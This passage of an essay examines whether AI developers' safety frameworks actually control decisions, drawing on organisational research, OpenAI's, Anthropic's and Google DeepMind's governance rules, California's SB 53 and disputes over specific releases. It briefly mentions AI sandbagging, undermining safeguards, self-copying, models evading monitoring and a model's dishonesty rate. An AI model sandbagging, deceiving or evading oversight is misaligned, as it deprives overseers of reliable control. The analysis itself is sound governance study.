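Closing the gap means checking the measure against what it stands for, which is easier in some fields than others. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI developers could borrow much of their governance from banks, airlines and nuclear operators, where risk officers and internal auditors have long worked. But sound ways to estimate the risk from an advanced AI model may not exist yet. Aviation and nuclear power became safer largely by learning from accidents, and a catastrophe caused by AI could be too large or too permanent to learn from.

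Defenders of the present tests can reply that an imperfect test is still worth running, because it produces a written result that somebody usually has to accept or dispute at a meeting. The result gives an engineer with a vague worry a number to cite, and a manager who ignores it may have to explain why later. Published rules also let outsiders notice changes. Google DeepMind's second framework included a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example. The third version replaced this with a vaguer comparison to "historical rates", which Stelling and colleagues could show because both texts were public.

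The two accidents support this reply only in part. The Baker Panel could trace what BP's managers had told a board committee between 1999 and 2005 because the annual reports still existed, and Haddon-Cave could show what was wrong with the Nimrod safety case because it existed in writing. But both inquiries came after people had died. Before the explosion, BP's executives either didn't receive the warnings about particular refineries or didn't respond to them effectively. The Nimrod's independent adviser also had a chance to object, but the safety case was approved with its errors.

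A record can also do harm by reassuring people who would otherwise have kept looking. The Baker Panel thought that injury rates had given BP false confidence. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* makes the same criticism of the Nimrod safety case, and adds that the safety case drew resources away from managing safety. An imperfect test is probably better than none if the people who act on the result know what it leaves out, but BP's managers might have been more careful with no figure for process safety than with one they misread.

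## The view that formal programmes can gain real control

Some programmes begin with little influence and gain it later. Sociologists call it recoupling when a policy that people used to ignore comes to govern what they do. If recoupling is common, a weak safety programme at a young company may be the early stage of a strong one, and critics who get it abolished as a sham would destroy something useful. But any company with a nominal programme can claim that it needs more time. Outsiders can use this view only if it helps them work out which programmes are likely to change, and why.

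### Promises that critics can quote

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013), in *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, argue that "aspirational talk", meaning statements about what a company would like to become, can lead to improvements even while the company falls short of it. Most writing on corporate social responsibility (a company's efforts on matters such as pollution and working conditions) treats such a gap between words and actions as a serious problem. The paper starts from the idea that people sometimes act by speaking, as when someone says "I promise" and so makes a promise that others can hold her to.

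Suppose a software company announces that it reviews every release for safety before shipping, when it actually reviews only half. The announcement is false, but an engineer can now quote it to her manager, a customer can ask to see the reviews, and a journalist can ask how many there were. After enough of these conversations, managers may find it easier to hold the reviews than to explain why they skipped them. If critics insisted that companies promise only what they already do, cautious companies would promise very little, and the engineer would have no such promise to quote.

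There is some evidence that people inside companies see it this way. According to a summary by Emerald Publishing, Koep (2018) interviewed corporate responsibility professionals from Britain, Ireland and the United States for her thesis, *Probing Aspirational Talk in CSR Communication*. She found that companies' public statements about their intentions set off action inside the companies and made them answerable to outsiders. One executive called such a statement a "commitment device", a step somebody takes now to make backing out later harder. The interviewees' jobs give them some motive to think that these statements matter. Their accounts make the mechanism plausible, but finding out how often it works would require comparing companies that made bold promises with similar companies that made none.

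Westphal and Zajac's research on unused incentive plans shows that a company can also benefit from a promise it doesn't keep. A promise probably binds a company only if someone who cares about it can find out whether the company kept it. The wording also matters. "We take safety seriously" doesn't help the engineer, because her manager can agree with it and still ship the product.

### Staff who believe in the rule

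A programme's staff can also give it real control, as Edelman found in equal opportunity offices. András Tilcsik described a more complete reversal in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a field study of a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal budgeting system, but its officials kept dividing the money in their old way and maintained the system for appearances. This still required people who understood formal budgeting, so the officials recruited some. The recruits believed in the system, and as they gained numbers and influence, the agency began to use it for real decisions.

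A formal programme can gain real control without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 20 percent of an agency's staff leave each year, regardless of their views, and every replacement supports the rule. The replacements will make up about 49 percent of the staff after three years and 59 percent after four, so most staff will then support the rule even if all the remaining original staff still oppose it.

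The recruits wouldn't have gained control through numbers alone if they had stayed in junior posts. The ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also believed in their work, but they lacked authority. A programme can also lose control through recruitment, if the believers leave first and the company replaces them with people who mainly want to ship products. Tilcsik's study shows that an empty rule can lead to the hiring of people who support it, but a single case can't show how many such rules lapse unnoticed instead.

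### A school where accountability became real

A new boss can get a dormant rule enforced much faster than staff turnover can. For *The Myth Incarnate* (2010), Tim Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school when American schools were under pressure to show "accountability" (roughly, following common standards and answering for results). Teachers at this school had been largely free to run their classrooms as they saw fit until a new principal enforced the policy. Carrigan (2020) explains in *Inhabited institutionalism* that Hallett was interested in how teachers and administrators brought their everyday work into line with the policy, and how their dealings with one another shaped what it meant in that school.

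The teachers called the result "turmoil". They lost routines they had relied on, and many resented it. Everyone could support the policy while it stayed on paper, but it caused conflict once somebody applied it.

In *Inhabited Institutionalism*, an encyclopedia entry on this line of research, Cleckner and Hallett conclude that recoupling can destabilise an organisation. It can even damage the organisation's legitimacy if members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere. In the entry's example of diversity policies, a serious attempt to reduce inequality can anger members of the dominant group who think it unfair, and also disappoint the people it was supposed to help.

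Resentment from product teams is therefore weak evidence that a safety programme has real control. People rarely complain about a review they can ignore, but engineers may also complain because the tests are bad or because, like BP's refinery staff, they have too many initiatives to deal with. Hallett's school shows that a rule can become binding, which is a separate question from whether children learned more as a result. Similarly, a binding safety rule may not reduce the danger it is meant to address.

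Stricter rules don't stop people from going through the motions either. Duncan and Everitt (2022), in *Instantiated Recoupling in Principals' Enactment of Teacher Evaluations*, studied how school principals assess their teachers under newer accountability rules. Much recent research had stressed how such rules force schools to tie practice to policy. Duncan and Everitt describe new forms of ceremonial conformity, in which people satisfied even these rules partly for show. A principal who has to evaluate every teacher will probably do so, but the policy can't easily make her write an honest evaluation of someone she has to work with for the next ten years.

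### Diversity programmes in 708 workplaces

One agency and one school are too few to show which features of a programme usually make a difference. The best evidence on that comes from employment. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of what each employer had done to promote diversity. They could then check whether the share of women and black people in management rose after an employer adopted a particular measure.

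They compared three approaches:

- Some employers made somebody responsible, for example by appointing diversity staff or setting up a committee.
- Some tried to reduce managers' bias through training and through feedback on how well each manager promoted diversity.
- Some tried to make women and minority workers less isolated, through mentoring and networks.

Assigning responsibility led to the broadest gains. Mentoring and networks had modest effects, and training and feedback were the least effective. All four worked better in workplaces that had made somebody responsible. Some programmes also had stronger effects at employers subject to federal affirmative action rules, who typically assigned a manager to handle compliance.

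The likely explanation is that nobody checks whether managers do anything differently after a training course, whereas a diversity manager stays on and can ask why a department has interviewed only white men for a post. Committees can have a similar effect if their members come from several departments, because each member can take a proposal back to their own department and see that colleagues act on it.

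Kalev and colleagues didn't assign programmes to workplaces at random. Employers who appoint diversity staff may care more about diversity, and would perhaps have promoted more women anyway. Comparing the same workplace before and after a change removes lasting differences between employers, but not the effect of a change in attitude that led an employer to appoint the staff and promote more women in the same year. *Authentic Compliance with a Symbolic Legal Standard*, a review essay by Plitmann that discusses this study, describes the apparent failure of diversity programmes as a central finding of the research. The overall record of such programmes is poor, so assigned responsibility did better than measures that mostly had little effect.

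The study still counts against the view that only a veto matters. A diversity manager can't usually block a promotion, yet workplaces that had one did better. Persistent attention from someone with a recognised job can evidently change many small decisions. It may do less for a safety programme, whose hardest test is often a single large decision where a powerful executive badly wants a particular outcome. A diversity manager who loses an argument can try again with the next vacancy, but a safety team may get only one chance to stop a dangerous release.

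### The case for frameworks that developers can revise

AI developers can cite much of this research to defend revising their safety frameworks. The frameworks date from 2023 at the earliest, and nobody had written rules for these dangers before. A threshold that looked sensible two years ago may turn out to be too high, too low or impossible to measure. A developer that couldn't change its framework would have to keep enforcing its early mistakes. Developers can close the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found only by revising these documents.

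OpenAI made this argument when it updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It called the framework a "living document" and said the changes drew on its own testing and on advice from outside experts. Some of the changes made the rules more specific. In addition to the existing report on a model's capabilities, the company now had to write a separate report on how it would design its safeguards and check that they worked. This gives reviewers more to object to, because a well-tested model may still have a filter that any determined user can get around.

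OpenAI also set out criteria for which capabilities it tracks. The harm a capability could cause has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing dangers, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Capabilities that don't yet meet these criteria can go on a second list for further research. In 2025 that list included sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and self-copying and adaptation without human help. OpenAI said it was working on ways to test for them.

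This second list is a good example of aspirational talk. OpenAI hadn't promised any particular safeguard against sandbagging, but a critic can ask a year later what became of the tests. The list's obvious weakness is that a danger has to be measurable before it can move to the tracked list, so the dangers that are hardest to measure may stay on the research list indefinitely. OpenAI could fairly reply that a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But the company then needs another way to act on serious dangers it can't yet measure, or the framework will repeat the problem BP had with its injury rates.

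Another argument for the developers is that safety staff who sit with the engineers can suggest changes while they are still easy to make, whereas a separate office may learn about a model only when it is finished. The departmental committees in the employment research give this argument some support, but the successful employers in that research had also made somebody responsible for the result. If every safety specialist reports to a product manager, and nobody outside the product teams has the job of checking whether the work was done, the company has the committee's mixed membership without the accountability that probably made it effective.

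### When the author can rewrite the rule

In both field studies, the rule gained control after people who wanted to enforce it acquired power over the work. In Tilcsik's agency, these were officials who rose far enough to influence budgets, and in Hallett's school, it was the principal. The rule also had to stay in place until then. If the agency's old guard had repealed the budgeting system as soon as the recruits started to use it, the recruits would have had nothing to enforce. Teachers at the school who disliked accountability couldn't repeal it because it came from outside.

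An AI developer's framework is in a weaker position because the company that must obey it can also rewrite it. The employment study suggests that such a framework can still have an effect, since private employers could mostly abolish their diversity committees whenever they liked, and the committees still made a difference. But those employers didn't control how the results were counted. The government collected figures on who worked in which kinds of jobs, and an employer couldn't improve them by redefining "manager" in its own diversity policy. AI developers generally choose their own thresholds and tests as well as their own rules, so they have more ways to keep a failure from being counted.

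A formal programme's control therefore depends largely on how hard it is to rewrite a rule at the moment it would stop something. Waiting for better evidence and then changing a threshold is ordinary learning, but making the same change in the week a profitable model crosses the threshold looks quite different. An outsider who sees only the old and new text may not be able to tell which happened.

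OpenAI's policy on its competitors shows how a developer can make it somewhat harder to rewrite its own requirements. If another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says that it may adjust its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. A company that only wanted a way out of its requirements wouldn't need so many conditions. However, for nearly all of these conditions, OpenAI itself decides whether they have been met. Outsiders can easily check only the public announcement. It is also the only condition that fits Christensen and colleagues' mechanism, because it gives critics a dated statement to argue with.

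A developer that wanted its framework to gain control could go further by requiring a delay before a weaker rule takes effect, so that the rule wouldn't apply to a model already awaiting release. It could also require such a change to have the consent of someone who doesn't answer to the chief executive. Neither step would stop it from correcting mistakes or tightening a rule overnight. If frameworks are maturing as their defenders hope, later versions should contain more such provisions, and the people who run the programmes should find it easier over the years to win arguments about releases.

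## Who takes the final decision under AI developers' safety frameworks

If a developer can rewrite its own framework, it matters who inside the company approves the changes and who can release a model that the safety staff want to hold back. OpenAI has published unusually detailed rules on both points. The basic arrangement has hardly changed since 2023. A staff committee advises, the chief executive decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The versions differ mostly in what the board is told without asking.

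### OpenAI's rules in December 2023

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the Preparedness team tested models, kept a scorecard of their risk levels and wrote a monthly report for the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), the company's leadership and the board. If the team thought a model had reached a new risk level, it submitted a case to the SAG. The SAG's chair passed the case to leadership with a draft of the next steps and sent the board a copy. Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone he designated, made the final decision, but the board could reverse it or order a different course.

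OpenAI also set two limits that look absolute but depended on how a model's risk was rated. It could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. Changes to the scorecard went through the same process as other decisions, so leadership apparently had the last word on the rating. A chief executive who disagreed with the testers could conclude that the model was within the limit instead of breaking it.

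The framework included two worked examples. In one, testers find that a new model is dangerously persuasive. In the other, they forecast that a model will reach a critical level of cyber capability within six months. Both times the SAG accepts the evidence, leadership agrees with the SAG, and the board does not overrule the decision. OpenAI gave no example of the chief executive rejecting the SAG's advice, and without a disagreement the examples cannot show who had real control.

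A clause in OpenAI's framework let leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group's participation, so that the group could not "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out the discussion. Such a clause is sensible in that a committee that fails to meet could delay an urgent repair as easily as a risky launch. However, OpenAI already had a separate fast track for emergencies, and it didn't restrict the clause to them.

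### The April 2025 version

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept the clause denying the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the ability to "filibuster", and tied the required reports more closely to individual releases. Suppose the company plans to launch a model on a Thursday. Staff run automated tests and send the SAG a report on the model's capabilities. The SAG concludes that the model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, so the staff also report on the safeguards. On Monday the SAG finds that users can get round the filter too easily, and recommends a delay. The chief executive may accept the remaining risk and launch on Thursday. If the board hears about his decision, it can reverse it, and the company can then withdraw the model from ChatGPT, but if OpenAI had published the model's weights, it could not recall the copies other people had already made.

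The SAG does make some decisions itself. It approves the company's threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This power is useful because managers could otherwise avoid a review by calling a new model a minor update. But leadership appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year unless leadership reappoints them, so those who want a second term have a reason not to object too often.

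Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive in practice decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The main text states that systems with High capability "must have" safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. Appendix B makes leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". The two passages are compatible if residual risk means only what is left once the safeguards are good enough. But the Safety Advisory Group's finding on whether they are good enough is itself a recommendation, which leadership can reject.

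The 2023 version entitled the board to receive the relevant documents without asking and required leadership to consult it on appointments to the SAG. Neither provision appears in Appendix B of the 2025 version. The board's safety committee instead gets "visibility into processes" and can require reports. OpenAI may still brief the directors just as often, but on paper they now have to know enough to ask. This could matter because, as Aghion and Tirole's argument about information suggests, a board can't reverse a decision it doesn't know about.

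Employees gained a clearer right to request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material. An engineer who learns this way that the chief executive rejected the SAG's advice can raise a concern under a separate company policy. OpenAI promises to investigate reported breaches and take proportionate action, but the framework doesn't specify which person or body receives the report, which could be a problem if the complaint is about the chief executive.

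The 2025 version also doesn't name the team that runs the tests. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, and the company denied it.

Changes to the framework follow the same process as releases. The SAG reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, and leadership decides. So the person who can accept a risk under the rules can also approve new rules, though the board can reverse either decision.

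### The board's safety committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and the company's heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, so several members were supposed to review their own work. The committee's first task was to examine the company's safeguards over 90 days and then make recommendations to the full board.

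One of those recommendations, which OpenAI adopted that September, was independent governance for safety and security. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became the committee's chair. Quartz listed the other members as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman. Altman was no longer a member. The company said the committee, together with the full board, would have the authority to delay a release until it had dealt with safety concerns.

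Appendix B, published seven months later, doesn't mention a power to delay. Under it, the committee reviews decisions and asks for reports, while the full board may reverse a decision. A board that can reverse a launch can presumably also postpone one, but only if the directors hear about the problem beforehand. The earlier promise was better in this respect because company leaders were also supposed to brief the committee on safety tests for major releases.

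The committee gained firmer outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could require safeguards, including halting a release, even where the framework's thresholds would allow the release. This power is stronger than the SAG's right to advise, and harder for the company to change alone. Soon afterwards, the Associated Press asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release. He declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential.

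### The statement of November 2026

OpenAI wrote in its 18 November 2026 post on staged safety reviews that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and overseen by the board's committee. The 2025 framework, by contrast, requires staff to submit a report to the SAG for every covered model before deployment.

The simplest explanation for "may" is that OpenAI has made consulting the SAG optional. If so, the group has lost even its guaranteed chance to advise, and the staff who prepare a release can choose whether to consult it. But the post covers many more decisions than the framework does, including routine ones about how to contain a model during training, and nobody would expect a committee of senior staff to review them all. "May" could then mean that the SAG sees some decisions it never saw before. It could also be loose drafting by someone who wasn't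 thinking about decision rights.

A blog post doesn't amend the framework. OpenAI had been rewriting the framework since the summer, but it still applied the existing version in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, which placed its Astra model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework" for the safety documents it wanted before major training runs.

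No replacement seems to have appeared before the November post, so the 2025 version probably still applied, which required the SAG to review every covered deployment. If OpenAI publishes a new version, the clause to check is the one on whether staff must send a model to the SAG or may choose to.

OpenAI's legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, didn't change who takes the final decision. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach when it published the new document in May, and the new document refers readers to Appendix B for details of deployment governance. It does give a role to the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which provides the company's models in the European Union. They oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI must also present material changes in this second framework to the board's committee and the Irish directors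 "for oversight", which doesn't clearly give either body the right to refuse them. It must publish the changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together after staff compiled a report on a model's capabilities or safeguards. If they decided to deploy the model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a separate body that can choose some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company.

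If both signatures were necessary, the officer had something close to a veto. The policy didn't explain what would happen if the officer and the chief executive disagreed, and an officer whom the chief executive could dismiss might hesitate to refuse to sign. Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, held the post in 2025. He was probably harder to ignore than a junior employee, but he was also among the people with the most to gain from the company's success.

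Anthropic went further than OpenAI on two points. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, so the chief executive couldn't loosen the rules alone. Staff could also report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who had to notify the board promptly if a breach created a material risk of catastrophe. These provisions show how Anthropic divided authority in 2025, under version 2.2 of the policy. It has since replaced that version with a third, so they may no longer apply.

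Google DeepMind has been less specific. The second version of its framework, from February 2025 (a third followed later that year), required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the response when a model came close to a dangerous capability. It named three internal councils as examples, joined by "and/or". A model that had reached a capability threshold could become generally available only after the appropriate body had judged the case for its safety adequate. That sounds like a right to approve, which is stronger than the SAG's right to advise. But an outsider can't tell which council would decide in a given case, who sits on it, or whether Google's chief executive could overrule it.

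| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Preparedness team | Staff, team not named | Staff, team not named | Staff, team not named |
| Who recommends | SAG | SAG | Staff who compile the report, with comments from experts | Staff who prepare the response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate" governance body |
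| Who can reverse | Board | Board | Not stated; board and trust told before deployment | Not stated |
| Who is told of a breach | Not stated | Recipient not named; employees use a separate company policy | Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board in serious cases | Not stated |

A power listed as "not stated" may still exist, since a company's board can normally overrule its managers even if the safety policy doesn't mention it. OpenAI's framework may also look worse than it is beside Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI states that its chief executive can reject the committee's advice. A company that refers to "appropriate bodies" may work in much the same way.

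### The GPT-4 test in India

One reported case shows how a company can bypass a committee whose approval it needs. OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was meant to approve major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in late 2022, before the board had approved it. The test reportedly included GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released. Microsoft first denied using an OpenAI model in those tests. It later acknowledged that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 that the board hadn't reviewed beforehand.

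Microsoft ran the test without asking the joint board, which it could do because it had the model and the servers. A record of the board's decisions would have shown no sign of this, just as the software company's coverage stayed at 100 percent when releases went out without review. A committee that wants its approval to count in such a situation needs either a technical means of keeping the model locked until it agrees or a reliable way to find out that someone has gone ahead.

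OpenAI's directors apparently had neither. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that they learned of the missing approval by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. This happened before the Preparedness Framework existed, and the company's procedures may have improved since. Still, the episode makes the 2023 promise to send the board documents without being asked look more valuable, and its absence from the 2025 version look like a greater loss.

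One small test in one country is weak evidence of how the joint board usually worked, and the participants may have thought that a limited trial didn't count as a release. The SAG has the power to settle the framework's scope, so it could resolve this kind of ambiguity if somebody brings the case to it.

### The board's attempt to remove Altman

A board that can't get a chief executive to follow its decisions can dismiss him. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, with a new board. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, and the fourth, D'Angelo, later joined the safety committee.

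The directors used their formal right to dismiss Altman, but they didn't control the employees, computers or money, without which the company would have been worth very little. Aghion and Tirole located real authority mainly in information, but here it came from the ability to leave or withdraw resources. The directors also had little chance of winning over the staff because they gave them few details of what Altman had done.

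OpenAI published the first Preparedness Framework a month later. The press saw the board's right to reverse decisions as a new check on Altman, for example in TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman*. The directors who received this right had just replaced a board that lost a fight with him, and they would almost certainly have remembered that when considering whether to use their veto.

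The crisis is still an imperfect test of the board's power over safety. A law firm that investigated for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown of trust and not from concerns about the safety of the company's products. Delaying a release for six weeks is a much smaller step than removing a popular founder. Employees who threatened to resign over Altman might accept a delay, or even welcome it, if the board could show them what was wrong with the model. The events of 2023 are good evidence that the board couldn't keep an extreme decision in place without support inside the company, but weaker evidence about ordinary decisions.

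### Whether OpenAI's framework guarantees any safeguard

In 2025, Sam Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's April 2025 framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They used a method from the study of technology that classifies whether an object demands, requests, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving. Applied to a policy, the method separates what a company must do from what it may do. They also found that the framework allowed OpenAI's chief executive to deploy systems with very dangerous capabilities.

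This reading of the text is hard to fault. Every safeguard depends on a judgement that leadership can make for itself, and the board may reverse that judgement but doesn't have to. The strictest rule requires OpenAI to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, but even then somebody has to decide that the model has reached that level and that the safeguards are adequate.

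But a guarantee is a demanding standard for a company policy, and few voluntary frameworks would meet it. Anthropic's two decision-makers could also have agreed to take a risk, and a board can usually amend what it has approved. The analysis is more useful for comparing frameworks, since it matters whether one person can waive a safeguard or several people have to agree.

The fact that leaders have the discretion not to act doesn't show that they have failed to act. OpenAI's leaders have at least sometimes used their discretion to hold back development. In the November 2026 post, OpenAI reported that it had paused internal training and withheld a model called GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the company's own account, and we can't tell from it whether the SAG had asked for these steps or whether leadership had resisted them.

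California's law may eventually narrow OpenAI's discretion, since it binds the company to its Frontier Governance Framework. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless added safeguards sufficiently reduce it. The company also has to document why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that justification might fail. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, but a regulator could compare the written justification with what the company knew at the time.

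The most direct evidence would be a list of the recommendations made by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and leadership's decision on each. OpenAI has promised to keep a record of the SAG's findings and reasons. It has also promised to publish its tests and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where necessary, for major deployments. It hasn't promised to publish the SAG's recommendations, so a chief executive could publicly explain his decision without disclosing that he had rejected the group's advice.

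## Whether the frameworks hold when following them is costly

Even without a record of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, outsiders can look at cases where following a published rule would have delayed a developer or cost it money. They can compare the rule with what the developer did, and check whether the developer changed the rule before, during or after each case.

Until recently, companies rarely had to give up much to follow their frameworks. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, weren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Rules that apply only to more dangerous models restrict companies very little until someone builds such a model.

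### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, has legally required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, explains that the framework must describe how the developer will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also bars developers from making misleading statements about their compliance.

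The law lets developers decide most of what goes into their safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, calls this a low floor because a company only has to choose a plan, be honest about it, and change it when necessary instead of breaking it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that this freedom may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards.

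Gallagher reports Ball's view in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a Midas Project article that mostly argues the opposite. Gallagher points out that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion. That is a fine of one dollar for every $730,000 of the company's value. Repeated violations would cost more, and a ruling that a company had misled the public would probably hurt it in other ways.

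A developer can also influence which of its promises become legally binding. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers that carry no binding safeguards. The detailed policy remained voluntary. OpenAI has had a similar split since May 2026, with the Frontier Governance Framework covering its legal duties. This may be why Nolan reported on a possible breach of the law in February but called the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment in July.

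A second document can add commitments as well as reduce them. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, then included harmful manipulation in its new document a year later.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and treated it as its first model with High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards at that level that include protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI hadn't put this protection in place and had therefore broken both its framework and SB 53.

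OpenAI said it had complied with the law. In its view, GPT-5.3-Codex needed the protection only if it also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but said that indirect tests and expert judgement, including the Safety Advisory Group's, showed that the model didn't have it.

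The critics' reading fits the table better. OpenAI wrote "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy in the column on harms, where it explained how a model could get round the company's monitoring, but put no such condition in the column on safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, had also identified cybersecurity as the only category to trigger safeguards of this kind. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

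OpenAI's reading has some support, though. The framework calls its safeguards "risk-specific", and if only autonomous models can cause the harm, protecting against it in other models may be pointless. In a separate table of capabilities that need more research, OpenAI also linked long-range autonomy to a report on misalignment safeguards.

But the framework already let OpenAI make this argument without treating the safeguards as unnecessary. "Lack of autonomous capability" is one of the claims the company can make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model couldn't cause severe harm. OpenAI would then have had to present its evidence and state how much risk remained. It avoided that requirement by making autonomy a precondition instead.

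There is no good test of whether a model is autonomous, which puts whichever side has the burden of proof at a disadvantage, whether critics must show that the model is autonomous or OpenAI must show that it isn't. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI had itself placed long-range autonomy on its research list in 2025, so under OpenAI's reading of the requirement, a required safeguard depended on a capability the company didn't yet know how to measure well.

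The framework's wording stayed the same. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, too late for anyone outside to object before release. According to Gallagher, OpenAI announced in the introduction to the safety report that it was activating the safeguards associated with the High level, but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI had ten months to correct the unclear rule, a common drafting mistake. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time.

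Nothing suggests that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety staff here. By the company's account, the Safety Advisory Group supported the finding on autonomy, so giving the group a veto would not have changed the outcome.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

The same month, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on a problem. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google evaluates a model again if an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

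The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, the spokesperson added that further safety evaluations by Google had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report. Gallagher infers from this that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model.

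Google's first answer doesn't address the rule, which applies to a large improvement even if the underlying model isn't new. The second answer would satisfy the rule if the tests took place, since the passage Gallagher quotes calls for evaluations and doesn't mention publishing them before launch. A model that scores higher on abstract puzzles isn't necessarily more useful to someone planning an attack, and some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning time. Google may have given users an inadequately tested model for a week, or it may have tested the model and explained itself badly.

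xAI had a rule with a number in it. In August 2025, six months after its own deadline, the company published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts for its user, as coding models often do. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in at 49 percent.

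The number made xAI's decision easy to check but didn't stop the release. Like the software company that called its releases "updates", xAI narrowed the rule's scope. All three companies kept their rules and argued that the rules didn't cover the case at hand.

These accounts come mostly from the Midas Project, which looks for violations and wants stricter laws. A company that quietly delayed a model to run the required tests would be much less likely to appear in its reports.

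### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

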